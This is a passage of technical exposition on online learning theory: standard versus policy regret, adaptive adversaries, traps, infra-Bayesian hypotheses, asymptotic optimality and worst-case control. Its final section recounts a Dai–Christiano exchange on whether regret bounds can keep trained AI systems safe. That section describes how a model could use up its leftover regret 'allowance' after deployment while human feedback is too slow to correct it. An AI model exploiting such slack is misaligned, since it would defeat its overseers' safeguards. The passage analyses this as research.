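Oesterheld and colleagues give a starker example, based on Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. Here p is the probability that the agent chooses option 1. Option 1 pays ¼ + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more.

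| p | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Agent's expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent's expected reward is ¼ + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4, which increases with p. Option 2's reward is never lower than option 1's, so expected regret is option 2's reward minus the agent's expected reward. This equals p²/4, which also increases with p. An agent that minimizes regret therefore always chooses option 2 and gets the lowest possible reward, a third of what it would get by always choosing option 1. Minimizing the competitive ratio leads to the same choice. If both options instead give a reward of ¼ + p/2, regret is zero whatever the agent does, even though always choosing option 1 is best.

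A deterministic BRIA earns at least 0.75 on average in the original version. Whenever it chooses option 1, p is 1 and the reward is 0.75, so a hypothesis that recommends option 1 and promises 0.75 always promises the correct reward. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that decision theorists disagree about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem.

Their examples show a problem with standard regret, but not with every comparison to a class of policies. Policy regret would score "always option 1" at 0.75, which is what it would actually have earned.

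The BRIA criterion can also permit much worse results than low regret. If two BRIAs play a game against each other, the criterion guarantees each only its maximin reward, the most it can secure with a single fixed move against the worst reply. In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, this reward is 0 because every throw has a reply that beats it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives both more than their maximin rewards. One of them can therefore lose about 99 rounds in 100 indefinitely. In their proof, the losing agent doesn't improve because its opponent plays the winning reply whenever it tests a more ambitious hypothesis. A learner with sublinear regret would average at least ½ against any opponent that can't foresee its random choices.

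The same theorem allows two BRIAs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while learners that minimize regret end up defecting. But the criterion also allows BRIAs to defect. It is also myopic, because it concerns only the reward in the current round.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

The fourth theory returns to regret but changes what the learner competes with. It starts from a problem with two learners in the same world. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class often lies outside it, as a BRIA does. If Alice's strategy lies outside the class Bob assumes, his assumption about her is false. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call this the "grain of truth" problem and note that finding a general, natural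 class that contains its own learners is still an open problem.

Infra-Bayesianism does not need a complete description of the other player. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) dates the theory's introduction to a series of posts by Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author called Diffractor in August 2020. For each action, an ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions without specifying which one applies. The environment can choose a different distribution from the set each round, and its choice can depend on everything the learner has done. The hypothesis is true as long as the environment always chooses from these sets.

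Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret for such hypotheses, which they call robust models. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. The value V of a hypothesis is the value of its best action. For a true hypothesis,

regret = T × V − (learner's expected total reward).

The comparator is therefore an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the environment will do within its limits.

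One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a robot that works among people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements well, but people are less predictable and may react to its past actions. Suppose the robot delivers parcels and, according to a true hypothesis, will be on time with probability 0.7 if it takes the lift, and with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 if it uses a crowded corridor. The values of the two routes are 0.7 and 0.5, so V is 0.7.

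If people always step aside, the corridor actually gives 0.9. In that case, a robot that always takes the lift has no regret against this hypothesis, although its standard regret would be 0.2 per round. The class could also include a hypothesis that gives the corridor a probability of at least 0.85. This second hypothesis is also true here, and its value is 0.85. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret against every true hypothesis must do about as well as the highest value among them. More precise hypotheses therefore raise the benchmark when they are true. A hypothesis that rules nothing out is always true, but it guarantees only the worst case.

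Even a deterministic agent can achieve this benchmark in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One true hypothesis is that the sure option pays ½ and the offer pays between 0 and 1. Its value is ½, and an agent that always refuses the offer has zero regret against it.

Appel and Kosoy don't use the best action in hindsight as a benchmark because it can be too demanding. They cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action must grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode. Their algorithm's regret against their own benchmark is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, for problems with S states, A actions and H steps in each of T episodes. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3) rather than √T.

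Their general method for finite classes uses a prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. Each bettor bets against the market's forecast when the forecast lies outside that hypothesis's set of distributions. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts stayed far outside a true hypothesis's sets, that bettor would profit reliably and end up with more than the total wealth, which is impossible. The forecasts must therefore come close to fitting every true hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses and an error of at most 1 per round, the total error against a true hypothesis is at most about 12 with 99% probability, for any number of rounds.

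A forecast can fit a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis is that the reward is at least 0.7, the market forecasts 0.9, and the real reward is always 0.8. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, but a learner that relies on the forecast will receive less than it expects every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecasts. This bettor has the same purpose as the rule that a BRIA must not overestimate.

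Unlike Hedge's guarantee, this one holds only if the class contains a true hypothesis. This is a much weaker condition than ordinary realizability, because the hypothesis can leave out whatever is too complicated to describe. But the more it leaves out, the lower its worst-case value tends to be.

Computing the learner's decisions can also be hard, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for problems with several steps is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak look for cases with an efficient learner. In the case they solve, actions and outcomes are lists of numbers, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the action to the average outcome but may not fully determine it. They introduce the idea with a simple learner that repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. Its set of possible outcomes starts very narrow and widens only when an average falls outside it.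 The learner then chooses the action with the best worst case within the set.

Because the set starts out narrow, the learner is optimistic about actions it hasn't tried, so it tries them. It may never learn everything the environment could do, but behaviour that never occurs can't reduce its reward. With blocks of about T^(2/3) rounds, its regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak's main algorithm runs in polynomial time and lowers the regret to order √T, the best possible rate, again up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so efficient learners for those are unlikely to exist.

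## What does regret mean when the world reacts to the learner?

Standard regret and policy regret differ only in the past actions they assume for the comparator. To make this exact, let the loss in round t depend on all the actions so far, and write it as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). Standard regret against a fixed action y is the sum over all rounds of

fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

Here y replaces only the learner's current action, and the learner's past actions stay in place. Policy regret is the sum of

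fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y),

where y replaces every action from the first round on. Past actions don't affect an oblivious adversary's losses, so the two sums are then equal.

Anyone with a full table of losses can calculate standard regret, but policy regret also requires knowing what would have happened if the learner had acted differently. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026), which uses policy regret for adapting systems, states that each comparison requires rerunning the choice of tasks, the users' responses and the state of the environment. It adds that the definition provides no way to do the rerun.

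### Low regret with poor results

A learner can lower its standard regret by reducing its own loss or by raising the losses of its comparators. Arora and colleagues describe a learner that does the second as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that whenever the learner takes action A, the adversary gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round, and that all losses are otherwise 0. A learner that always takes A loses 1 in every round after the first. On the recorded losses, so does every other action, so the learner has no regret, even though always taking any other action would have lost nothing.

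The same problem arises in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, without such an odd adversary. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. We assume that if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
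|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 1 | 0.2 |

The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, the two fixed policies compare as follows.

| Learner | Total payoff | Best fixed action on the recorded moves | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 600 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
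| Always defects | 200.8 | 200.8 | 0 | 399.2 |

The 1,000 in the first row is what a player would get by defecting every round against an opponent who never retaliates, but tit-for-tat would have defected from the second round on.

Any learner with sublinear standard regret ends up defecting here. Whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting gives a reward at least 0.2 higher than cooperating, so each round of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to the learner's regret against "always defect". With two actions and 1,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound is about 19. Hedge therefore cooperates at most 93 times on average, and its total reward is at most about 257, less than half of what it would get by cooperating throughout.

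Low policy regret requires the opposite behaviour. A learner that alternates between the two moves gets 1 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates again, an average of 0.5. To average nearly 0.6, it has to cooperate in almost every round, and its standard regret is then close to 0.4 per round. So no learner can have sublinear regret of both kinds against tit-for-tat. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states this kind of conflict as a general theorem about environments with short memories. The Simplified Adversarial Offer has the same structure, since always refusing has high standard regret but no policy regret.

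The conflict goes away if both players learn slowly. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that Hedge and similar algorithms are stable, meaning that changing the last few moves they have seen hardly changes their action probabilities. If both players use stable algorithms with low standard regret, both also have low policy regret, at least when the comparator replaces only the learner's last m actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two Hedge learners both defect and get 0.2 per round, with little regret of either kind. Cooperating alone wouldn't help either of them, because the other would keep defecting.

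### Traps

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary whose losses depend only on the learner's first action.

1. Pick an action y that the learner takes in the first round with some positive probability p.
2. Give every action a loss of 0 in the first round. From then on, give every action a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and a loss of 0 if it wasn't.
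3. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1).
4. Taking any other action throughout would have lost nothing, so the learner's policy regret is at least p(T − 1).

The learner's standard regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in every round.

A learner with k actions cannot avoid high regret by choosing its first action uniformly at random, which makes p only 1/k. The adversary can instead make the learner's least likely first action the only safe one. The learner takes that action with probability at most 1/k, so its policy regret is at least (1 − 1/k)(T − 1). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 9,000.

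A wrong first action puts the learner in a trap, a situation from which no later action can recover good performance. Neither more computing power nor seeing the losses of all the actions would have helped, because the learner has no information about the trap until it is inside.

Some algorithms can also have linear policy regret without a trap. One is Exp3, a version of Hedge for bandit feedback. Arora and colleagues consider an adversary that copies Exp3's calculations and sets each action's loss to the probability Exp3 gives it. The probabilities even out, so with two actions Exp3 loses about ½ per round. If a player stuck to either action, their average loss would tend to zero, because the copied algorithm would keep lowering that action's probability.

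### Holding each action for a block

Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the adversary has bounded memory, meaning that each round's losses depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. In the game above, tit-for-tat has m = 1. Arora and colleagues give a method that turns any bandit algorithm with low standard regret against adaptive adversaries into one with low policy regret.

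1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, ask the bandit algorithm for an action and take that action for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, report the average loss to the algorithm as if the block had been a single round.

If R(J) is the algorithm's standard regret bound for J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

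The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, each counting for τ rounds. The second covers the start of each block, when the adversary's losses still depend on actions from the previous block. Once the learner has held an action for m rounds, the losses are the same as if it had always taken that action, so this affects at most m rounds per block. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end.

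Longer blocks raise the first term and lower the second. If R(J) grows like J^q, the best block length is of order T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and the policy regret is of order T^(1/(2−q)). Exp3 has q = ½, which gives blocks of order T^(1/3) and policy regret of order T^(2/3).

Against tit-for-tat, for example, a learner with a million rounds would use blocks of 47. Cooperating for a block earns at least 0.59 per round, while defecting for a block earns at most 0.22, so the learner can now see that cooperation is better. The bound on its policy regret is about 42,700, or 0.043 per round, so the learner earns at least 0.557 per round on average. Exp3's bound on standard regret is only about 3,100, but an algorithm that meets that bound earns little more than 0.2 per round.

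Regret of order T^(2/3) is the best possible for bandit feedback in general. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues credit the matching lower bound to a 2014 paper by Dekel and co-authors. The bound already holds for an adversary that only penalizes the learner for changing its action. The block method also works for swap regret and for comparators that switch actions a limited number of times.

### Opponents that are forgetful and predictable

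Later work extends policy regret to Markov games, in which the players' actions also change the game's state. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each, and the opponent chooses its policy for each episode in response to the learner's policies. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that limiting the opponent to a short memory is no longer enough.

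| Limits on the opponent | Policy regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| None | Proportional to T |
| Responds only to the learner's last m policies | Can grow exponentially with H |
| Also follows the same response rule in every episode | Can grow with the number of policies, until it is proportional to T |
| Also responds consistently | Of order √T |

Even with a fixed response rule, an opponent can treat one secret policy well and all others badly. The learner has to search for that policy, and trying similar ones gives no hint. With 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions, there are 2^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^30. A consistent opponent responds the same way at a given state and step whenever the learner's policies agree there. If the opponent also remembers only the current policy, the learner has to learn just 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 responses. Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency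 is natural for opponents who pursue their own interests rather than only trying to harm the learner.

For opponents with longer memories, the learner first plays each new policy for m − 1 episodes without collecting data, so that the opponent's memory contains only that policy when data collection starts. The √T rate doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound, because that bound is for settings where losses can change arbitrarily over time, while here the game and the opponent's response rule stay fixed.

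*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same rate when the learner can't see the state directly. The learner keeps a set of models that fit its data, picks the most optimistic one and follows the best policy for that model. It keeps the first policy for up to 2 episodes, the next for up to 4, then 8 and so on, stopping early if the model no longer fits the data. The result requires that the observations reveal enough about the state and that the opponent's response vary smoothly with the learner's policy. A matching lower bound of order √T holds even for an opponent who never adapts, so under these conditions the opponent's adaptation doesn't worsen the rate.

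All these comparators are fixed actions or policies that the learner commits to in advance. Liu and colleagues allow comparators that react to the opponent and change over time, such as tit-for-tat. By their measure, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout have sublinear regret. They also show that an opponent who remembers only one round can still respond to a single defection forever if it remembers its own moves too. Consider an opponent who cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. A single defection makes it defect in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every round after that.

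Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of the past to fade exponentially. If that influence halves each round, for example, anything before the last 10 rounds can change the probability of a move by only about 0.05% once those 10 rounds are fixed. This excludes strict tit-for-tat, because one move takes its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0, but it allows a version that occasionally makes mistakes.

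*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) drops the memory limit and instead restricts the total effect of the learner's past on the losses to order √T. An adversary with a trap violates this restriction because one action changes every later loss. An adversary that adds a loss each time the learner changes its action can also violate it, despite having a short memory.

### Competing with every program

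The block method competes with a fixed list of actions. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends the idea to all computable strategies. The learner sees only its own losses and works in turns that can each last several rounds.

1. Treat every program as an expert, and give a program of L bits a starting weight of w = 2^(−L).
2. Let a program join in turn w^(−16), so that only finitely many programs are active at any time.
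3. In turn t, explore with probability t^(−1/4) by picking an active program at random according to its weight. Otherwise, pick the program with the best estimated record, after adding a penalty for length and some random noise.
4. Give the chosen program control for t^(1/16) rounds, rounded down.

The periods of control eventually become longer than any fixed memory, but they grow slowly. Each lasts one round until turn 65,536, and then two rounds until turn 43 million. *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) uses periods of t^(1/8) rounds for a finite list of experts, and these periods reach two rounds at turn 256.

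After T rounds, the learner's regret against a program with weight w is of order

(1/w)^22 + ln(1/w) × T^(9/10).

Average regret therefore falls like T^(−1/10), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many rounds. Poland and Hutter can improve the rate to nearly T^(−1/3), where halving takes a little over 8 times as many, but this raises the power of 1/w in the bound's first term, which is already enormous. For a 10-bit program, which joins after about 10^48 turns, that term is about 10^66. Poland and Hutter call the bounds irrelevant in practice except for small classes, and note that a good strategy for a moderately complex task might need 500 bits.

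Much of this regret comes from bandit feedback. Hedge receives feedback on how every expert would have done, so its regret depends on the logarithm of 1/w. Here, giving one program control reveals little about the others, and with n unrelated options the regret must grow at least as fast as √n.

The learner also isn't computable, because it can't determine whether a program will ever finish. Poland and Hutter fix this by stopping each program after a number of steps that grows with time, such as 2^t. The resulting learner is computable and has low regret against all bounded policies.

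When the world reacts to the learner, a learner can have low regret and still do much worse than a comparator would have done in its place. Poland and Hutter write that their learner does almost as well as any computable strategy "in a certain sense", by which they mean that each program's losses are computed on the history that the learner actually produced. They give the example of a world in which the learner can pray or curse. It starts in heaven, where it loses nothing, but cursing once sends it to hell, where it loses 1 in every round forever. A learner that explores will sooner or later curse. The program that always prays is then scored in hell too, so the learner has low regret against it. The theorem holds, but the program would have stayed in heaven if it had been in control from the start.

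The growing periods of control bring the two scores together only in some environments. Poland and Hutter's condition is that a computable strategy can, from any point where it takes over, reach an optimal course of events within a fixed number of steps. Tit-for-tat meets this condition because one round of cooperation restores the opponent's cooperation.

A learner can fail even when recovery is always possible, if recovery takes too long. Suppose a learner in hell at time t can return to heaven by praying for t rounds in a row. Poland and Hutter's learner almost surely ends up in hell forever, because it explores too often to complete t consecutive rounds of prayer.

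Poland and Hutter's simulations of the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way, show a similar effect. Their learner eventually dominates any opponent who gives way after the learner defects a fixed number of times in a row, however large that number is. But it gives way to AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward. AIXI learns faster but fails to dominate the stubborn opponents. Poland and Hutter doubt that any one balance between exploring and using what one has learned is best in every environment.

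### Why learning theory assumes that mistakes are reversible

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from rewards in environments with states. Much of the theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. This limits how much reward the agent can lose from each mistake. If the agent can get back to a good state within 50 steps and loses at most 1 per step, 1,000 bad experiments reduce its total reward by at most about 50,000. Over a million steps, that averages 0.05 per step, and the average keeps falling if experiments become rarer. If the environment contains a trap, a single experiment can make the agent lose all its later rewards.

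Bounded memory is a condition of the same kind. Arora and colleagues compare it to a result by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that an agent can eventually learn to do well in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes.

Restricting the comparator class can have a similar effect without an explicit assumption about recovery. In *Relax but stay in control*, Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2018) study environments whose costs can change arbitrarily over time but whose rules for moving between states are fixed and known. They assume an oblivious environment and obtain an already known regret bound of order √T. Each comparator is a policy with a single long-run distribution over states, so its starting state makes no difference in the long run.

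In the world of heaven and hell, this restriction excludes the one policy worth comparing with, which is to always pray. An agent that always prays stays wherever it starts, in heaven or in hell, so the policy has two possible long-run outcomes and is not in the class. Every policy in the class sometimes curses in heaven, and so ends up in hell. A learner that curses in the first round therefore has almost no regret against any of them.

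### What an asymptotically optimal agent has to try

One could drop the assumption of ergodicity and ask only that the agent eventually behaves as well as possible from wherever it is. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this standard. Both use the value of a policy, which is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in some class, the gap between its value and the best achievable value tends to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero. The paper proves that no computable agent meets even the weak standard for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

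Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best value achievable from its current position. In a trap, every policy does equally badly, so the agent counts as optimal. Sublinear policy regret is a stricter requirement because it compares the agent with what was possible at the start. Traps therefore make sublinear policy regret impossible but leave asymptotic optimality possible.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that meet the weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, in every computable environment. They prove by contradiction that a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often, provided it keeps getting chances to and the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever.

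1. Suppose the agent keeps getting chances to take some action, but takes it only n times in total.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent takes the action for the (n + 1)th time, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never takes the action again, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves in the same way.
4. In the second environment, the agent could get a value of 1 at every such chance. Its actual value stays below 1 by some margin, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.

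For plans with several steps, the proof repeats this argument one step at a time.

Suppose the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to carry out a plan that has a 1% chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving 100 attempts is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is less than 1 in 20,000. Since it makes infinitely many attempts, it destroys itself with probability 1. The only alternative is that the opportunities stop coming. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer harm itself has lost most of its abilities. Weakly optimal agents face the same outcome if the opportunities keep making up a fixed share of the time.

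The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction happens, so it could come after a very long time. The theorem also relies on a very large class of environments, including ones in which a seemingly fatal action leads to endless reward. If designers could rule those environments out, the agent would not need to test for them. Cohen and colleagues reply that they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, and that the real world doesn't fit the small, fully visible models that most theory uses. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing out.

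A Bayesian agent can make the same choice. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always pays ½. Action 1 either never pays or starts paying 1 at some unknown time, and the agent considers these equally likely. The chance that action 1 pays from the start is ¼. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start and returning to action 0 if it fails has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 at time 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent never tries again, even if action 1 starts paying at time 101.

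This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, and neither is AIXI, which may stop exploring for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop, given what exploring everything leads to. But an agent that stops exploring may earn much less reward than it could have, so they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

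## Does low regret rule out a catastrophe?

A regret bound limits how much more the learner loses in total than the best expert, but not how its losses are spread over the rounds. The same regret could come from many small losses or a few enormous ones. Hedge's bound assumed losses between 0 and 1. If the loss in a single round can be as large as B, the bound becomes B times as large. With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, that is about 1,858 × B. The bound therefore permits the learner about 1,858 more losses of size B than the best expert suffers, however severe a loss of that size is.

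More rounds lower the permitted rate of such losses but raise the permitted number, which reaches 18,585 after 100 million rounds.

Losses can't be negative, so no single loss can exceed the learner's total, and a bound on the total also limits the largest loss. But every loss is at most B anyway, so this helps only if the bound on the total is below B. With 1,000 experts, Hedge's regret bound is already 1.86 × B in the first round, which is too large to rule out a loss of B.

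A catastrophe can happen even if the comparator class contains a perfect expert and the learner is as good as possible. Suppose there are 1,024 experts, only one of which is safe, and the learner doesn't know which. In each round, a random half of the experts with clean records cause a catastrophe, and any expert that has caused one keeps doing so. After 10 rounds, only the safe expert has a clean record. Until then, whichever expert the learner follows has at least an even chance of causing a catastrophe. The learner therefore suffers at least five catastrophes on average, and its chance of avoiding them all is at most 1 in 1,024. If it always follows an expert with a clean record, its expected regret is exactly five catastrophes after 10 rounds and doesn't grow after that, so its average regret per round quickly goes to zero.

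A designer could instead judge the learner by the product of its payoffs, which is zero if any payoff is zero, or bound violations of a safety constraint separately from the loss. A designer could also bound the largest deviation directly, as is common in control theory.

### The smallest peak a controller can guarantee

Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, finds the exact value of such a bound for a very simple system. A single number x measures how far the system is from its target. It starts at 0 and changes every round according to

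next x = a × x + u + w.

The controller sees x and chooses the input u. An adversary chooses the disturbance w, which lies between −1 and 1. The controller is told only that the constant a lies between −Δ and Δ. If a is 5, an uncorrected deviation grows fivefold every round. The peak is the largest distance from 0 that x reaches.

Ho proves that the lowest peak any controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ. With Δ = 5, the adversary can force a peak of 6 as follows.

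1. At the start x is 0, so a × x is 0 whatever a is. The adversary uses the disturbance to move x to a distance of at least 1 from the target, and the controller learns nothing about a.
2. The controller has to choose its next input while a could still be 5 or −5. For one of these values, a × x pushes in the same direction as the input, or the input is zero and doesn't help.
3. The adversary adds a disturbance of 1 in that direction, so x ends up at least 5 + 1 = 6 from the target.

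The controller that achieves this peak tracks the interval of values of a that fit everything it has seen. It then chooses the input that would bring x back to 0 if a were the midpoint of that interval. Because the disturbance is at most 1 in either direction, each observation confines a to a window of width 2/|x|, which is narrower the farther x is from 0.

Suppose Δ = 5 and the first disturbance moves x to 1. The midpoint is 0, so the controller does nothing. The next value of x determines how much damage is still possible.

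| Next value of x | Values of a that remain possible | Largest possible deviation one round later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 to 5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |

The adversary can't both cause a large deviation now and keep the controller uncertain for later. Ho proves that under this controller, the size of the deviation times the length of the interval never exceeds 2Δ. The next deviation is at most 1 plus half that product, so it never exceeds 1 + Δ.

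Common ways of learning about an unknown system do worse by this standard. If a controller makes a test push of size η at the start, its worst peak is at least 1 + (1 + η)Δ, or 11 when Δ is 5 and η is 1. The test push increases the deviation, and the system multiplies that deviation by a before the controller can use what it learned. A controller that experiments for a while and then commits to one estimate of a also has a worst peak of at least 11 here. If its test pushes at the target are never larger than the disturbances, the adversary can cancel them exactly, so the controller commits without having learned anything and its worst peak is infinite.

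### Low regret with an unlimited peak, and the reverse

Ho also measures controllers by their regret against a planner who knows a. The planner cancels each deviation after one round, so its x is only ever the latest disturbance. This is a form of policy regret, because the planner is scored on the deviations that would have occurred under its own control. Policy regret deals with the problem of comparators that never acted, but it is still a difference between totals.

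Ho builds a controller with low regret and an unlimited peak. It counts a cost of 1 for each round in which x is more than 1 + ε from the target, where ε is a small positive number. The planner never incurs this cost. The controller adds occasional test pushes to the midpoint controller, for instance in rounds 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, where each round number is the square of the one before. Each push is larger than the last, and their size grows without limit.

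A huge push takes x far from the target, where a single observation determines the value of a very precisely. The controller then recovers within a few rounds, so each push adds at most 3 to the regret, apart from a fixed amount for the early rounds. Only four pushes occur in the first million rounds, and the fifth comes after about 4.3 billion rounds. Regret is therefore of order log log T, far below Hedge's √T bound. But the peak has no upper bound. With Δ = 5 and ε = 0.5, even the first push has size at least 36, six times the best possible peak.

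By contrast, the midpoint controller can have high regret even when x stays close to the target. Suppose the cost is now the distance of x from the target, Δ is 5 and a is 1. The adversary moves x to 1/6 in the first round and then leaves the system alone. The observation window runs from −5 to 7, so it doesn't rule out any value of a. The midpoint therefore stays at 0, the controller does nothing, and x stays at 1/6. The planner would have removed the deviation after one round, so the controller's regret is (T − 1)/6, or about 167,000 after a million rounds.

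These two constructions use different costs, but Ho shows that the conflict also arises under a single cost. When the cost for both controllers is the distance from the target, the one with test pushes can have regret of order √T by doubling the time between pushes and making their size proportional to the square root of the time. Its peak is still unlimited, which is possible because regret of order √T allows a single loss of order √T.

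| | Midpoint controller | Controller with test pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst peak | 1 + Δ | Unlimited |
| Regret when counting rounds with a large deviation | Bounded | Grows with the number of pushes |
| Regret when adding up the deviations | Proportional to T | Of order √T |

So which controller has the lower regret depends on how the designer counts the cost. Neither way of counting shows that one controller has an unlimited peak.

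The setting leaves out much of what makes real systems difficult. The controller sees x exactly, starts at the target, and can use inputs of any size without penalty. The constant a must also stay fixed. If it could change every round, no controller could guarantee a finite peak once Δ is 1 or more. For systems described by n numbers instead of one, Ho conjectures that the best possible peak grows like Δ^n. The results on test pushes also don't carry over to every objective. Ho cites work by Anders Rantzer in which the best controller for an objective that adds up squared deviations sometimes does explore.

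This problem also has no traps, since a large enough input can bring x back from anywhere, but the best possible peak may still be too high. That peak is 1 plus half the width of the range of possible values for a. Suppose a machine breaks when x is more than 4 from its target. With Δ = 5, no controller can guarantee that the machine survives. The designer would have to narrow the range for a to a width of 6 or less before switching the machine on.

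### Regret left over from training

A controller with test pushes can have low regret for billions of rounds while its worst round is still to come. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, raised a similar concern about trained models in an online discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano proposed building capable AI systems by having a model solve a hard task through many easier subtasks, then training it on them. He hoped to rely on a regret bound for the model.

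Dai objected that a regret bound works like an allowance. If a model's regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, it could answer the next 1,000 questions incorrectly and still satisfy the bound. Christiano agreed that developers couldn't use up this allowance during training, because they would need to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

Christiano thought a guarantee about average performance was enough. On any sequence of queries, the model's average performance would be at least that of any model in the comparator class, minus an arbitrarily small constant. He accepted that the model could give 1,000 bad results in a row, but said one could guarantee a good result by running the task 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training.

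This reply makes sense for the task Christiano had in mind, in which one model tests whether a second model ever fails catastrophically. If the tester does badly 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are wasted, but that doesn't mean the second model fails on 10% of its inputs. Repeated testing could therefore turn an average guarantee for the tester into a worst-case guarantee for the model it tests. But if the tester's own outputs could cause a catastrophe, running it 1,001 times would only create more chances for one.

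The argument also requires some model in the comparator class to be good at testing, as Christiano confirmed when Dai asked. *Online guarantees and AI control* gives an example of a demanding comparator class for a predictor, namely every strategy a living human could implement.

Dai then asked what would happen after deployment. The model might incur the "missing" regret at any time, for example because the data had changed, and would then need more feedback to keep performing well. If AI systems think much faster than people, human feedback could be too slow. Developers would then have to either accept a slower system than their competitors' or continue without enough feedback to ensure safety.

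Christiano conceded that a system could incur regret in this way. He added that this is true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned system could get its new training data directly from the world. He thought that if his overall approach worked, people would more likely than not eventually have to answer only very small queries, or none. If not, he wasn't sure that any formal guarantee was possible, though he still expected things to turn out fine.

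A change in the data can cause even more mistakes than Dai's allowance suggests. Suppose Hedge runs for a million rounds with two experts. The first expert is right for 900,000 rounds and then always wrong, and the second is right only when the first is wrong. Hedge keeps following the first expert after the change and makes about 100,000 mistakes in a row. But the first expert is still better overall, so Hedge's regret is only about 294, well within its bound of 589.

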